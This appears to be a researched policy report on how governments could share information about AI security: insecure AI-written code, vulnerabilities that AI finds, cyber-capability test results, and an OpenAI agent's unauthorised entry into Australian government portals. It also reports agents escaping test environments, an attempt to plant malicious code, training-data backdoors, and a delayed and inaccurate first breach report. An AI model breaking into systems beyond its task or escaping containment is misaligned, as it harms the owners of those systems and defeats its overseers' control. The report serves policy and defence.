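# How governments can exchange information on the security of AI-generated code, AI agents and AI models

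## What governments would exchange, and who holds the information now

Governments exchange information on AI security when one tells another about a danger that an AI system has created or revealed, such as a security flaw in widely used software or a program that has broken into a foreign computer. The practice is new and inconsistent, largely because the company that built the model usually learns of a problem first, from its own tests and logs. Its home government may learn second, if a law or voluntary agreement provides for it. The government whose systems are at risk may learn last, or by chance.

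Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was running the agent internally and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator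 and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The harm appears to have been slight. The portal holds non-sensitive statistics, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence that the agent had reached personal information, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) reported his complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, since 83 days passed before it wrote. But the last nine days passed inside the Australian government, and an earlier email to the same inbox would not have prevented that part of the delay.

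### Four kinds of information

An AI-generated solution is anything an AI system produces or does to complete a task: a piece of code, a software fix, a design, or the steps an agent takes on a network. The model itself is also relevant when its security determines whether the result is safe. Governments could exchange four kinds of information about these solutions, and different parties initially hold them.

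One kind of information governments could exchange is about flaws in code written by AI systems. A coding model that produces an insecure login page for one customer may produce much the same page for thousands of others, in many countries. Any of those customers, or a researcher inspecting their code, could be the first to notice the flaw. The model's developer may be no better able to see it than they are.

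AI systems also find vulnerabilities in software that people wrote, sometimes long ago, and that many organisations share. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner did not permit. Whoever runs the search learns of the flaw first, and a warning about it also shows hostile readers where to attack. The US government has begun to involve itself in finding and fixing such flaws. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Its work includes voluntary coordination of scanning and patching with industry and the operators of critical infrastructure.

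Governments would also exchange information on harmful acts by agents, such as the Medicare break-in. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, lists other incidents from the preceding months in which agents escaped from test environments and got into outside companies' systems, or tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. In such cases, the developer has the record of what the agent did and the victim has the traces on its own machines, so each needs the other's information.

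The remaining kind of information concerns the model itself. Testers may find that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks or help to make a biological weapon. A developer may discover that someone has tampered with a model or stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a backdoor, a hidden way to change a model's behaviour, in models of very different sizes. Developers elsewhere who build on a poisoned model can inherit the fault without being attacked themselves.

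A single event can fall under several of these headings, and the heading on the message probably affects who reads it. OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", although the text explained that an OpenAI model had found the way in and used it. The agency's staff handled it as a vulnerability, checking that the flaw was real and telling their technology executives about a potential weakness. If the subject line had described an intrusion by a foreign company's AI agent, someone might have told the prime minister's office sooner.

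### Sharing, reporting, notification and response

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes or nearly causes serious harm, though legal definitions differ. People use several terms loosely for how such incidents should be handled, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. "Frontier" is the usual word for the most capable models of the day.

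The Forum describes information sharing as an ongoing exchange of findings and warnings that no single event triggers. It runs in several directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting starts when an event meets set criteria, and typically runs one way, from a company to an authority, usually because a law or an order requires it. In incident response, the developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead the work of containing the damage and recovering from it under time pressure.

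These definitions leave out notification, in which one government tells another about a specific incident within an agreed time. An event triggers notification, as it does incident reporting, but a regulator can fine a company for failing to report, and no authority has similar power over states.

| Activity | What starts it | Direction | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | No single event | Several ways | Developers, AI institutes, cyber agencies, researchers |
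| Incident reporting | An event that meets a set test | Company to authority | Developers, to regulators |
| Notification | An incident that concerns another state | Government to government | Cyber agencies and foreign ministries, mostly case by case |
| Incident response | Discovery of the incident | Depends on the event | The developer's teams, the victim's teams and, in serious cases, government agencies |

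The Forum argues that a company will say less in a sharing group if joining exposes it to reporting duties. The same reasoning should hold between states. An AI institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would hesitate to mention an unfinished result to a foreign colleague if the remark counted as formal notice. The Forum also warns against deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, since these lead to unreliable early reports.

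The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, and it wants narrow definitions and only voluntary sharing of near misses. GovAI wants mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. The dispute matters abroad because a home government can pass on only the information it receives. OpenAI's agents also breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Californian officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report, but OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. A foreign government that relied on California's mandatory reports would therefore not have learned of the breach. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved on either side. The Medicare agent was also an internal one,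 which supports GovAI's case for reporting incidents from internal use.

Within governments, this knowledge is spread across several bodies. AI institutes know what models can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Tanner and colleagues point out that the June executive order set up a separate route, under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and that it is unclear whether the two will connect. Cyber response teams, the national or company teams that handle computer security incidents, know how to get a flaw fixed, but AI-related vulnerabilities often fit poorly with existing procedures for disclosing software flaws, according to *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI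 security*. Regulators hold the companies' reports, and foreign ministries hold the diplomatic contacts. A foreign government with a question about an AI agent may need to consult all four.

### The forums that exist

The most developed arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum's, which includes no government. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information. *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories: flaws in frontier models, threats to those models, and "capabilities of concern" such as help with weapons or offensive hacking. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and repairing their own systems. The Forum says the first year brought concrete improvements at member firms, though its brief describes no cases. The agreement suits findings about a model's capabilities or its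 theft. It suits the Medicare warning poorly, because the flaw was in an Australian server, not a model, and no Australian official was among the recipients. The Forum is exploring how to share information with governments. It takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to its slides for a US government workshop, also titled *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

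Among governments, the G7 group of large advanced economies has discussed the subject most. Its digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026 and committed to discuss making risk assessments comparable, but their declaration creates no channel for sharing information about incidents (G7, 2026). Tanner and colleagues report that incident sharing came up again at the leaders' summit in Évian in June. In their statement, the leaders also called for financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information on the risks of frontier models, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026).

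Digital ministers from the G7, which does not include Australia, came closest to addressing this kind of exchange at an online meeting on 20 October. The chair's statement called for a coordinated approach to identifying risks and incidents and sharing information about them, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), which drew on the Japanese government's translation. The statement also raised the option of a dedicated high-level group. A footnote shows why one might be wanted, listing four existing G7 channels: a digital working group, a cybersecurity group of national agencies, a group of financial cyber experts and a group on the foreign-policy side. A serious AI incident could fall to any of them. The G7 also backs a reporting framework, to which 31 organisations had responded by October, but developers use it to describe how they follow a voluntary code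 of conduct, and it was not designed for urgent warnings.

The United Nations' strength, by contrast, is its broad membership. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports broad closing calls for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of governance. Costa Rica made a more practical proposal, recorded in a United Nations transcript, that states agree on shared terms, comparable risk classes and interoperable incident reporting before the next session, in New York in May 2027. A forum of this size can settle vocabulary and lets states without their own AI institutes speak, but it is unsuited to sharing secrets or urgent warnings. Some of the experts whom Tanner and colleagues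 convened found the discussion abstract, and they noted that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting.

Two later initiatives deal more directly with incidents. On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot in which interested countries would agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then test ways of exchanging it securely. Wong had in mind aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Twelve days later nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). In cautious wording, they recognised the value of sharing timely information on serious incidents between governments, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism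 would help". Neither the United States nor China signed it, and CeSIA, a French safety group, said that the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

Pairs of governments can go further. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on 13 October, the two countries will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and emerging risks. They will send sensitive reporting through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. These channels can carry secret material, but only among states that already trust one another. Rivals need a separate channel, and the United States and China agreed in September 2026 on one for AI incidents, which is still at the planning stage. Even channels between allies are limited, because a company may hold the information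 and send it elsewhere. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, but the company that held the information sent the Medicare warning to a public inbox.

### What an exchange has to settle

Any arrangement between governments has to answer seven questions, and the Medicare case raises nearly all of them.

1. What should one government tell another? The agent took both public and non-public data, but apparently no patient records, and states could reasonably disagree on whether that deserves a formal notice.
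2. When is the message due? The clock could start at the break-in, at the company's discovery of it, or when the home government finds out.
3. By which line does it travel, and who is awake at the other end?
4. In what confidence? Australian staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before their government was ready to.
5. With what proof? OpenAI offered supporting evidence, and Services Australia still needed until 15 September, with help from penetration testers, to confirm that the flaw existed.
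6. What reply does the sender get, beyond an acknowledgement?
7. What does each side then do, and how much of it can they agree on beforehand?

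## Security flaws in AI-written code, and flaws that AI finds

A warning's usefulness to another government, and the harm it could do in the wrong hands, depend on what it is about. A government could safely publish that a popular coding model writes insecure login pages, but it would tell very few people about an unrepaired flaw in software that controls power stations. A test result showing that a new model can break into well-defended networks falls between these cases, because the overall finding can be public but the details of the break-in should probably stay private.

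### How AI-written code becomes insecure

Before writing code, a coding agent reads files already in the project so that its own code will fit in. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents copy security flaws from those files into new code. Flaws can also come from a model's training data. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), security experts examined 120 failed attempts by six agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original program's code from memory, including the vulnerability that the program's developers had since fixed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so more than any other model in the test.

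An agent also lacks knowledge that a programmer inside the organisation would have. Users usually tell it what the software should do, but not who may use the software, which data it must withhold or which addresses it must never contact. Wu and colleagues found that agents did best where a simple check at the relevant point in the code would prevent the flaw. Agents produced code that worked and was secure in 34.3% of attempts when the danger was a memory error, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it. The figure was 0.7% when the danger was showing information to the wrong person.

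Another problem is that language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Packages are bundles of ready-made code that developers download from public registries. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that Spracklen and colleagues collected more than a million recommendations from 16 models. Of these, 19.7% named a package that did not exist, and the models invented 205,474 different names. An attacker who registers one of those names can put anything in the package, and developers who trust the model will install it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) ran the same prompts on newer models and found that the threat remains.

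Models also accept false package names that users supply. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a request for help with a non-existent package that fooled 16 of 17 models. When asked about a different imaginary package, the model with the lowest error rate in that study attributed it to Microsoft, which takes away a developer's reason to check. Invented names may be the easiest faults in AI-written code for governments to exchange, because they are short and exact, and a recipient can look them up in the package registry within seconds.

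Human reviewers might catch many of these faults if they had time to read the code, but Sun and colleagues consider it largely infeasible to review so much of it. They cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, in which 68% used coding agents daily at work. Google reports that agents generate 75% of its new code. Developers also rate AI-written code as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary, and skip critical review, according to research summarised in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026).

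### How often it happens

Wu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba or the National University of Singapore, ran the broadest of the recent tests. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one and asked agents to write it again. They varied how much code was missing, from a single function to a large part of the program. With three sizes for each vulnerability, this made 450 tasks in seven programming languages. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded.

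The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, but its code was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks. The others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. In one task, Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, rebuilt a feature for importing files and wrote 33 checks of its own. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests, and a customer trying out the feature would have seen nothing wrong. But it failed all four security tests because it used a standard tool in its unsafe default setting.

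When the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Of the three other models they retested, two gained more than 15 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained about one. Most tasks still ended in insecure code. A government could safely pass on the advice to add such a sentence.

Sun and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested whether insecure code already in a project makes an agent's new code less secure. They gave agents identical tasks in two versions of a project, one with secure code nearby and one with flawed code. In 20 pairs of tasks from real projects written in C and C++, the share of secure results was on average 35.4% lower when the neighbouring code was flawed. The effect was much smaller in 96 tasks that involved building a new web application beside existing ones. Insecure existing applications cut the share of correct and secure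 results by 3.4% on average, compared with having no existing applications.

When asked to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. Instructions to be careful reduced the copying but did not stop it. Secure surrounding code made new code safer, so repairing an old flaw may also prevent future ones. Governments with large, old software systems therefore have a reason to fix known weaknesses before they let agents extend those systems.

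Studies of code already in use give lower rates. *Securing AI-Generated Code* reports that Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 files attributable to AI tools on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them. Rates were highest in Python. The failure rate in Wu and colleagues' test was about three quarters, but the difference is probably due more to method than to the models. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases in which security mattered, while many files on GitHub do nothing that an attacker would care about.

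### What the tests miss

None of these figures shows that AI writes worse code than people do. Wu and colleagues did not test human programmers on their tasks, and every task came from code where the original developers had left a vulnerability. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that two earlier studies of programmers working with AI assistance reached partly conflicting conclusions. It compares agents' changes with human changes in the same projects, which is a better way to answer the question.

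A successful attack in a test proves that a flaw exists, but code that withstands the attack may still have other flaws. Only a machine-checkable proof can rule out a whole class of flaw. Sun and colleagues note that their tests look for particular weaknesses and could miss others, so the true rate of insecure code may be higher than the measured one. Their study also left out deliberate sabotage, in which someone plants bad examples for agents to copy. Wu and colleagues gave each agent a single attempt, without internet access or a human reviewer, which is less than a careful company would do before releasing a product.

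The largest gap for governments is that the studies count flaws in separate programs but do not measure how widely one model has spread the same flaw. Wu and colleagues offer some evidence on this. All six agents produced secure code for only 19 of the 450 tasks, while exactly one agent succeeded on 62. Since models fail on different tasks, a warning would need to name the model and version as well as the type of flaw. The result also suggests having a second model review the first one's work.

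### Flaws that AI finds in shared software

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to find vulnerabilities in widely used software. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking skills Anthropic judged too dangerous for general release. About 50 partners searched their own software for flaws. Within roughly a month they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

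Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but judged that only 62.4% merited a high or critical rating. A government that received such findings unchecked would therefore get mostly real flaws, many of them rated too severely.

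Repairs have been much slower than discovery. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source projects, about 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had been fixed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by November, with 217 marked as fixed. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, also reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

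Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, accepts part of this criticism but objects that the ledger covers only open-source work and omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own products. Mozilla's 271 repairs alone exceed the ledger's total, which supports the objection. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 flaws verified through the project, and the partners' own searches probably account for much of the difference. Even so, the small number of recent fixes in the ledger is hard to explain away, and sending more warnings to the same overworked maintainers would not help them. A foreign government might do more good by offering them people or money.

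### Why a national finding becomes an international matter

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a software library that encrypts connections on billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to run a fake bank website that looked entirely genuine to visitors. The maintainers had fixed the library before Anthropic described the flaw, but each manufacturer still has to put the new version into its products, and each owner then has to install the update. Those manufacturers and owners are spread over many countries, and some of the owners are governments.

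Suppose a national cyber agency finds a flaw like this while checking its own systems. It could protect its own copies and say nothing, which would leave every other country exposed. If it reports the flaw to the maintainers, they will publish a fix, and attackers can study the fix to learn where unrepaired systems are weak. An agency that also spies abroad may be tempted to keep the flaw secret for its own use. Rules on disclosing vulnerabilities deal with these conflicts, but whatever the agency decides will affect people outside its jurisdiction.

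Keeping a flaw secret also delays attackers for less time than it used to, because other users of capable AI models can search the same public code. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similarly capable models within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI had very capable ones by November. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used in servers and devices worldwide, received more than a thousand security fixes in October.

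So far, attackers seem to be using AI mainly against weaknesses that defenders already know about. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses were new. VulnCheck likewise found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that credit Anthropic. For now, a message that gets foreign agencies to install an existing fix may prevent more harm than one about a secret flaw. This could change quickly if attackers start using the newest models to search for flaws themselves.

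### Which governments learned about Mythos

Governments learned about Mythos Preview at different times and in different ways. Before the announcement, Anthropic briefed the US cyber defence agency CISA, the Commerce Department and senior federal officials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The National Security Agency, which protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, received access to the model.

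The United Kingdom could test Mythos Preview itself, through its AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI found that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a small company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK technology ministry (DSIT) and the NCSC, describes how government staff then used frontier models in weekly sessions to scan the government's public code for flaws.

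Most of Europe had far less information. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico asked officials from eight national cyber agencies about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's agency confirmed that talks had begun, and it had not been able to test the model. According to heise online's *Anthropic*, European authorities had to rely on the media and, at best, on conversations with American colleagues. Those conversations are a form of information sharing, but they depend on personal contacts.

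On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of software to governments. The US government then issued an export control directive to suspend all access to the successor models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned in June that access was no longer possible. An unsigned web post, *Anthropic Grants EU Cybersecurity Agency Access to Test Restricted Mythos 5 Model*, quotes a European Commission spokesperson as confirming that ENISA later began testing Mythos 5. ENISA reportedly did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

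Governments could arrange access to the model's findings without access to the model itself. ENISA does not need Mythos to act on a list of flaws in software that European hospitals use. In November, though, only 7,349 of the findings in Anthropic's ledger were public. Most governments could not see the details of the other 30,000 or so, some of which were duplicates or withdrawn. There are good reasons to hold back details until a fix exists, but under this arrangement a company decides which governments learn about flaws early, within limits that the US government sets.

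### Findings about what a model can do

AISI tests new models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range is meant to test whether a model can find its own way into a network whose designers left no deliberate opening. AISI gave the models a single goal, to gain administrative control of the research systems, and did not help them reach it.

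*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on a cyber range used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

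*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several limits to these results. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public would not get the same performance from them. The network had automatic protection but no human or AI defenders to respond to an intrusion, and one important Windows security feature was off. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. However, AISI noted that a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

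AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities. A model meets this threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Results from one simulated network are limited evidence about real critical systems, but these come from a government body that does not sell the models.

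Other governments would struggle to obtain such evidence alone. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and only OpenAI could supply versions of the models without safeguards. OpenAI's customers, and the networks an attacker might target, are in many countries. A foreign cyber agency would want to know which defences slowed the models down, so it could recommend them at home. It would also want to know the cost per attack, because many more targets are worth attacking when an intrusion costs $168 than when it takes a skilled team weeks.

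AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. A government without advance notice from the UK or OpenAI would have had no time to prepare before the release. The NCSC responded to the results the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), urging organisations to review their risk assessments. Allies sometimes issue such warnings together, as the Five Eyes partners did in June when they said that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months.

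Findings about what models can do also go out of date quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that in April the best available model beat a small, weakly defended network in fewer than a third of its attempts, and describes the advance since then. A government that based its autumn plans on the April result would have badly underestimated the danger.

### How the three types compare

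| | Flaws in AI-written code | Vulnerabilities AI finds in shared software | Findings about a model's capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees it first | Customers, or researchers who inspect the code | Whoever runs the search: an AI developer, a software supplier or a government with access to a model | The developer, and any AI institute that tests the model before release |
| How quickly the information loses value | Slowly: code already written stays flawed after a new model replaces the old one | Quickly if attackers find the flaw too; otherwise once users have installed the fix | Within months, as newer models overtake the result |
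| Who could misuse it | Attackers who search many products for the same mistake, or who register an invented package name | Criminals and foreign intelligence services, for as long as systems remain unrepaired | Few people could misuse the headline result; attackers could copy the methods |
| What a recipient could do with it | Search its own code for the pattern, block the package name, change its instructions to agents | Install the fix, or isolate the affected systems until there is one | Strengthen defences before release, update risk assessments, question the developer |

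## Which AI incidents one government should report to another

A notification rule must specify which events count, how soon the warning is due and who must send it. The Medicare breach is a good test of such rules because the harm was slight and the delay was long. Most existing rules depend on how much harm an incident has done, so they would not have required a warning about it.

### The Medicare breach, day by day

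Reports differ by a day on when the agent got in. Prime minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). According to the emails tabled in parliament, the agent got in between 4 and 5am on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States, so some reports count 84 days until OpenAI's warning and others 83. The table uses Australian time and draws on the tabled emails, press accounts, and the dates of OpenAI's notices to each agency given in Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

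| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia and tells Victoria's health department about a separate incident | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency | 88 |
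| 18 September | OpenAI tells the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales | 91 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese discloses the breach; OpenAI tells the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare about its agents' activity there | 97 |

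OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and another 29 to report it. It found the activity only because it had begun reviewing old training and test runs after its agents breached Hugging Face in July. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on Australian and American press reports, the company says it delayed its report because it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The post also says that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, and that Altman did not mention the break-in.

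OpenAI's first account was inaccurate despite the extra weeks. In its email of 10 September, the company said that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys that open other systems). By the end of the month, it was saying that the model had retrieved some. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces most of that later statement. An agency that believed the first message would have had less reason to change its passwords at once. A short warning in August, marked as preliminary, would have been no less reliable and would have arrived four weeks earlier.

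No US agency or AI institute appears to have told the Australian government about the incident. According to every published account, the government learned of it from OpenAI's own message. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which an American counterpart would most naturally have called, was among the last to hear. It is not publicly known whether the US government knew before 10 September. If it did not, it could not have told Australia, even through a perfect channel.

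The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), called the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious cyber activity but were not designed to identify an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the incident was novel, so they did not consider its wider implications early. This is a reason to avoid reporting thresholds that depend on whether an event seems new or important. The technical staff who see the first message are poorly placed to judge that, but they can usually tell whose system an agent entered.

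### What the agents reached

Albanese described one breach, but OpenAI's statement named four organisations. At Services Australia, the model ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. At the crime statistics bureau, a model obtained system settings and logs. At the Victorian health department, agents retrieved the configuration of a reporting system and summary figures from surveys. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they failed to get past access controls, and what they downloaded appears to have been public already. OpenAI said the agents reached no individual medical or crime records at any of the four. By 10 October, the company had given notice of a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

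The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incursion the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Some security researchers doubted that it was a hack. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported on 25 September that the portal's archived code directed visitors to a part of the service that needed no login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was still unclear whether it was a hack "in the normal sense of the term".

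OpenAI's later statement weakens this doubt. The company said that its model had found a way to gain non-public access and had taken unauthorised actions. Running commands and writing files on another organisation's server also goes well beyond reading a page left unprotected by mistake. The doubt is stronger for the other sites. OpenAI said it was unclear how accessible the Victorian data should have been, since that depended on the agency's own policies. A rule that covers "unauthorised access" will therefore produce honest disagreements about which events count, and often only the system's owner will be able to settle them.

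### The other breaches, and Europe's response

The Australian case was not the only one. OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, and in July Anthropic disclosed three incidents involving its own models. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Anthropic said that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny. No rule obliged Anthropic to supply this information. A government that hears about one company's breach will want to ask other developers whether their models have done the same, and learning that a developer has searched and found nothing helps it decide where to focus its effort.

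The European Commission has more power to question companies. By mid-October it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

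The companies may have a defence, because the EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that reaches the live internet from inside a laboratory does not clearly fall into either category. If the exclusion applies, the largest reporting regime in force would not cover the most common kind of incident in 2026.

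### Four sets of rules

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has written the broadest definitions of AI incidents and hazards. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) adds 29 criteria for describing an event, such as when and where it happened, how severe the harm was and who suffered it. Neither document makes reporting mandatory.

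Under these definitions, the Medicare break-in was at least a hazard. A state could reasonably argue either way about whether it was also an incident. As far as anyone knows, nobody lost medical privacy, but the government had to investigate and repair its systems, which a state might or might not count as harm.

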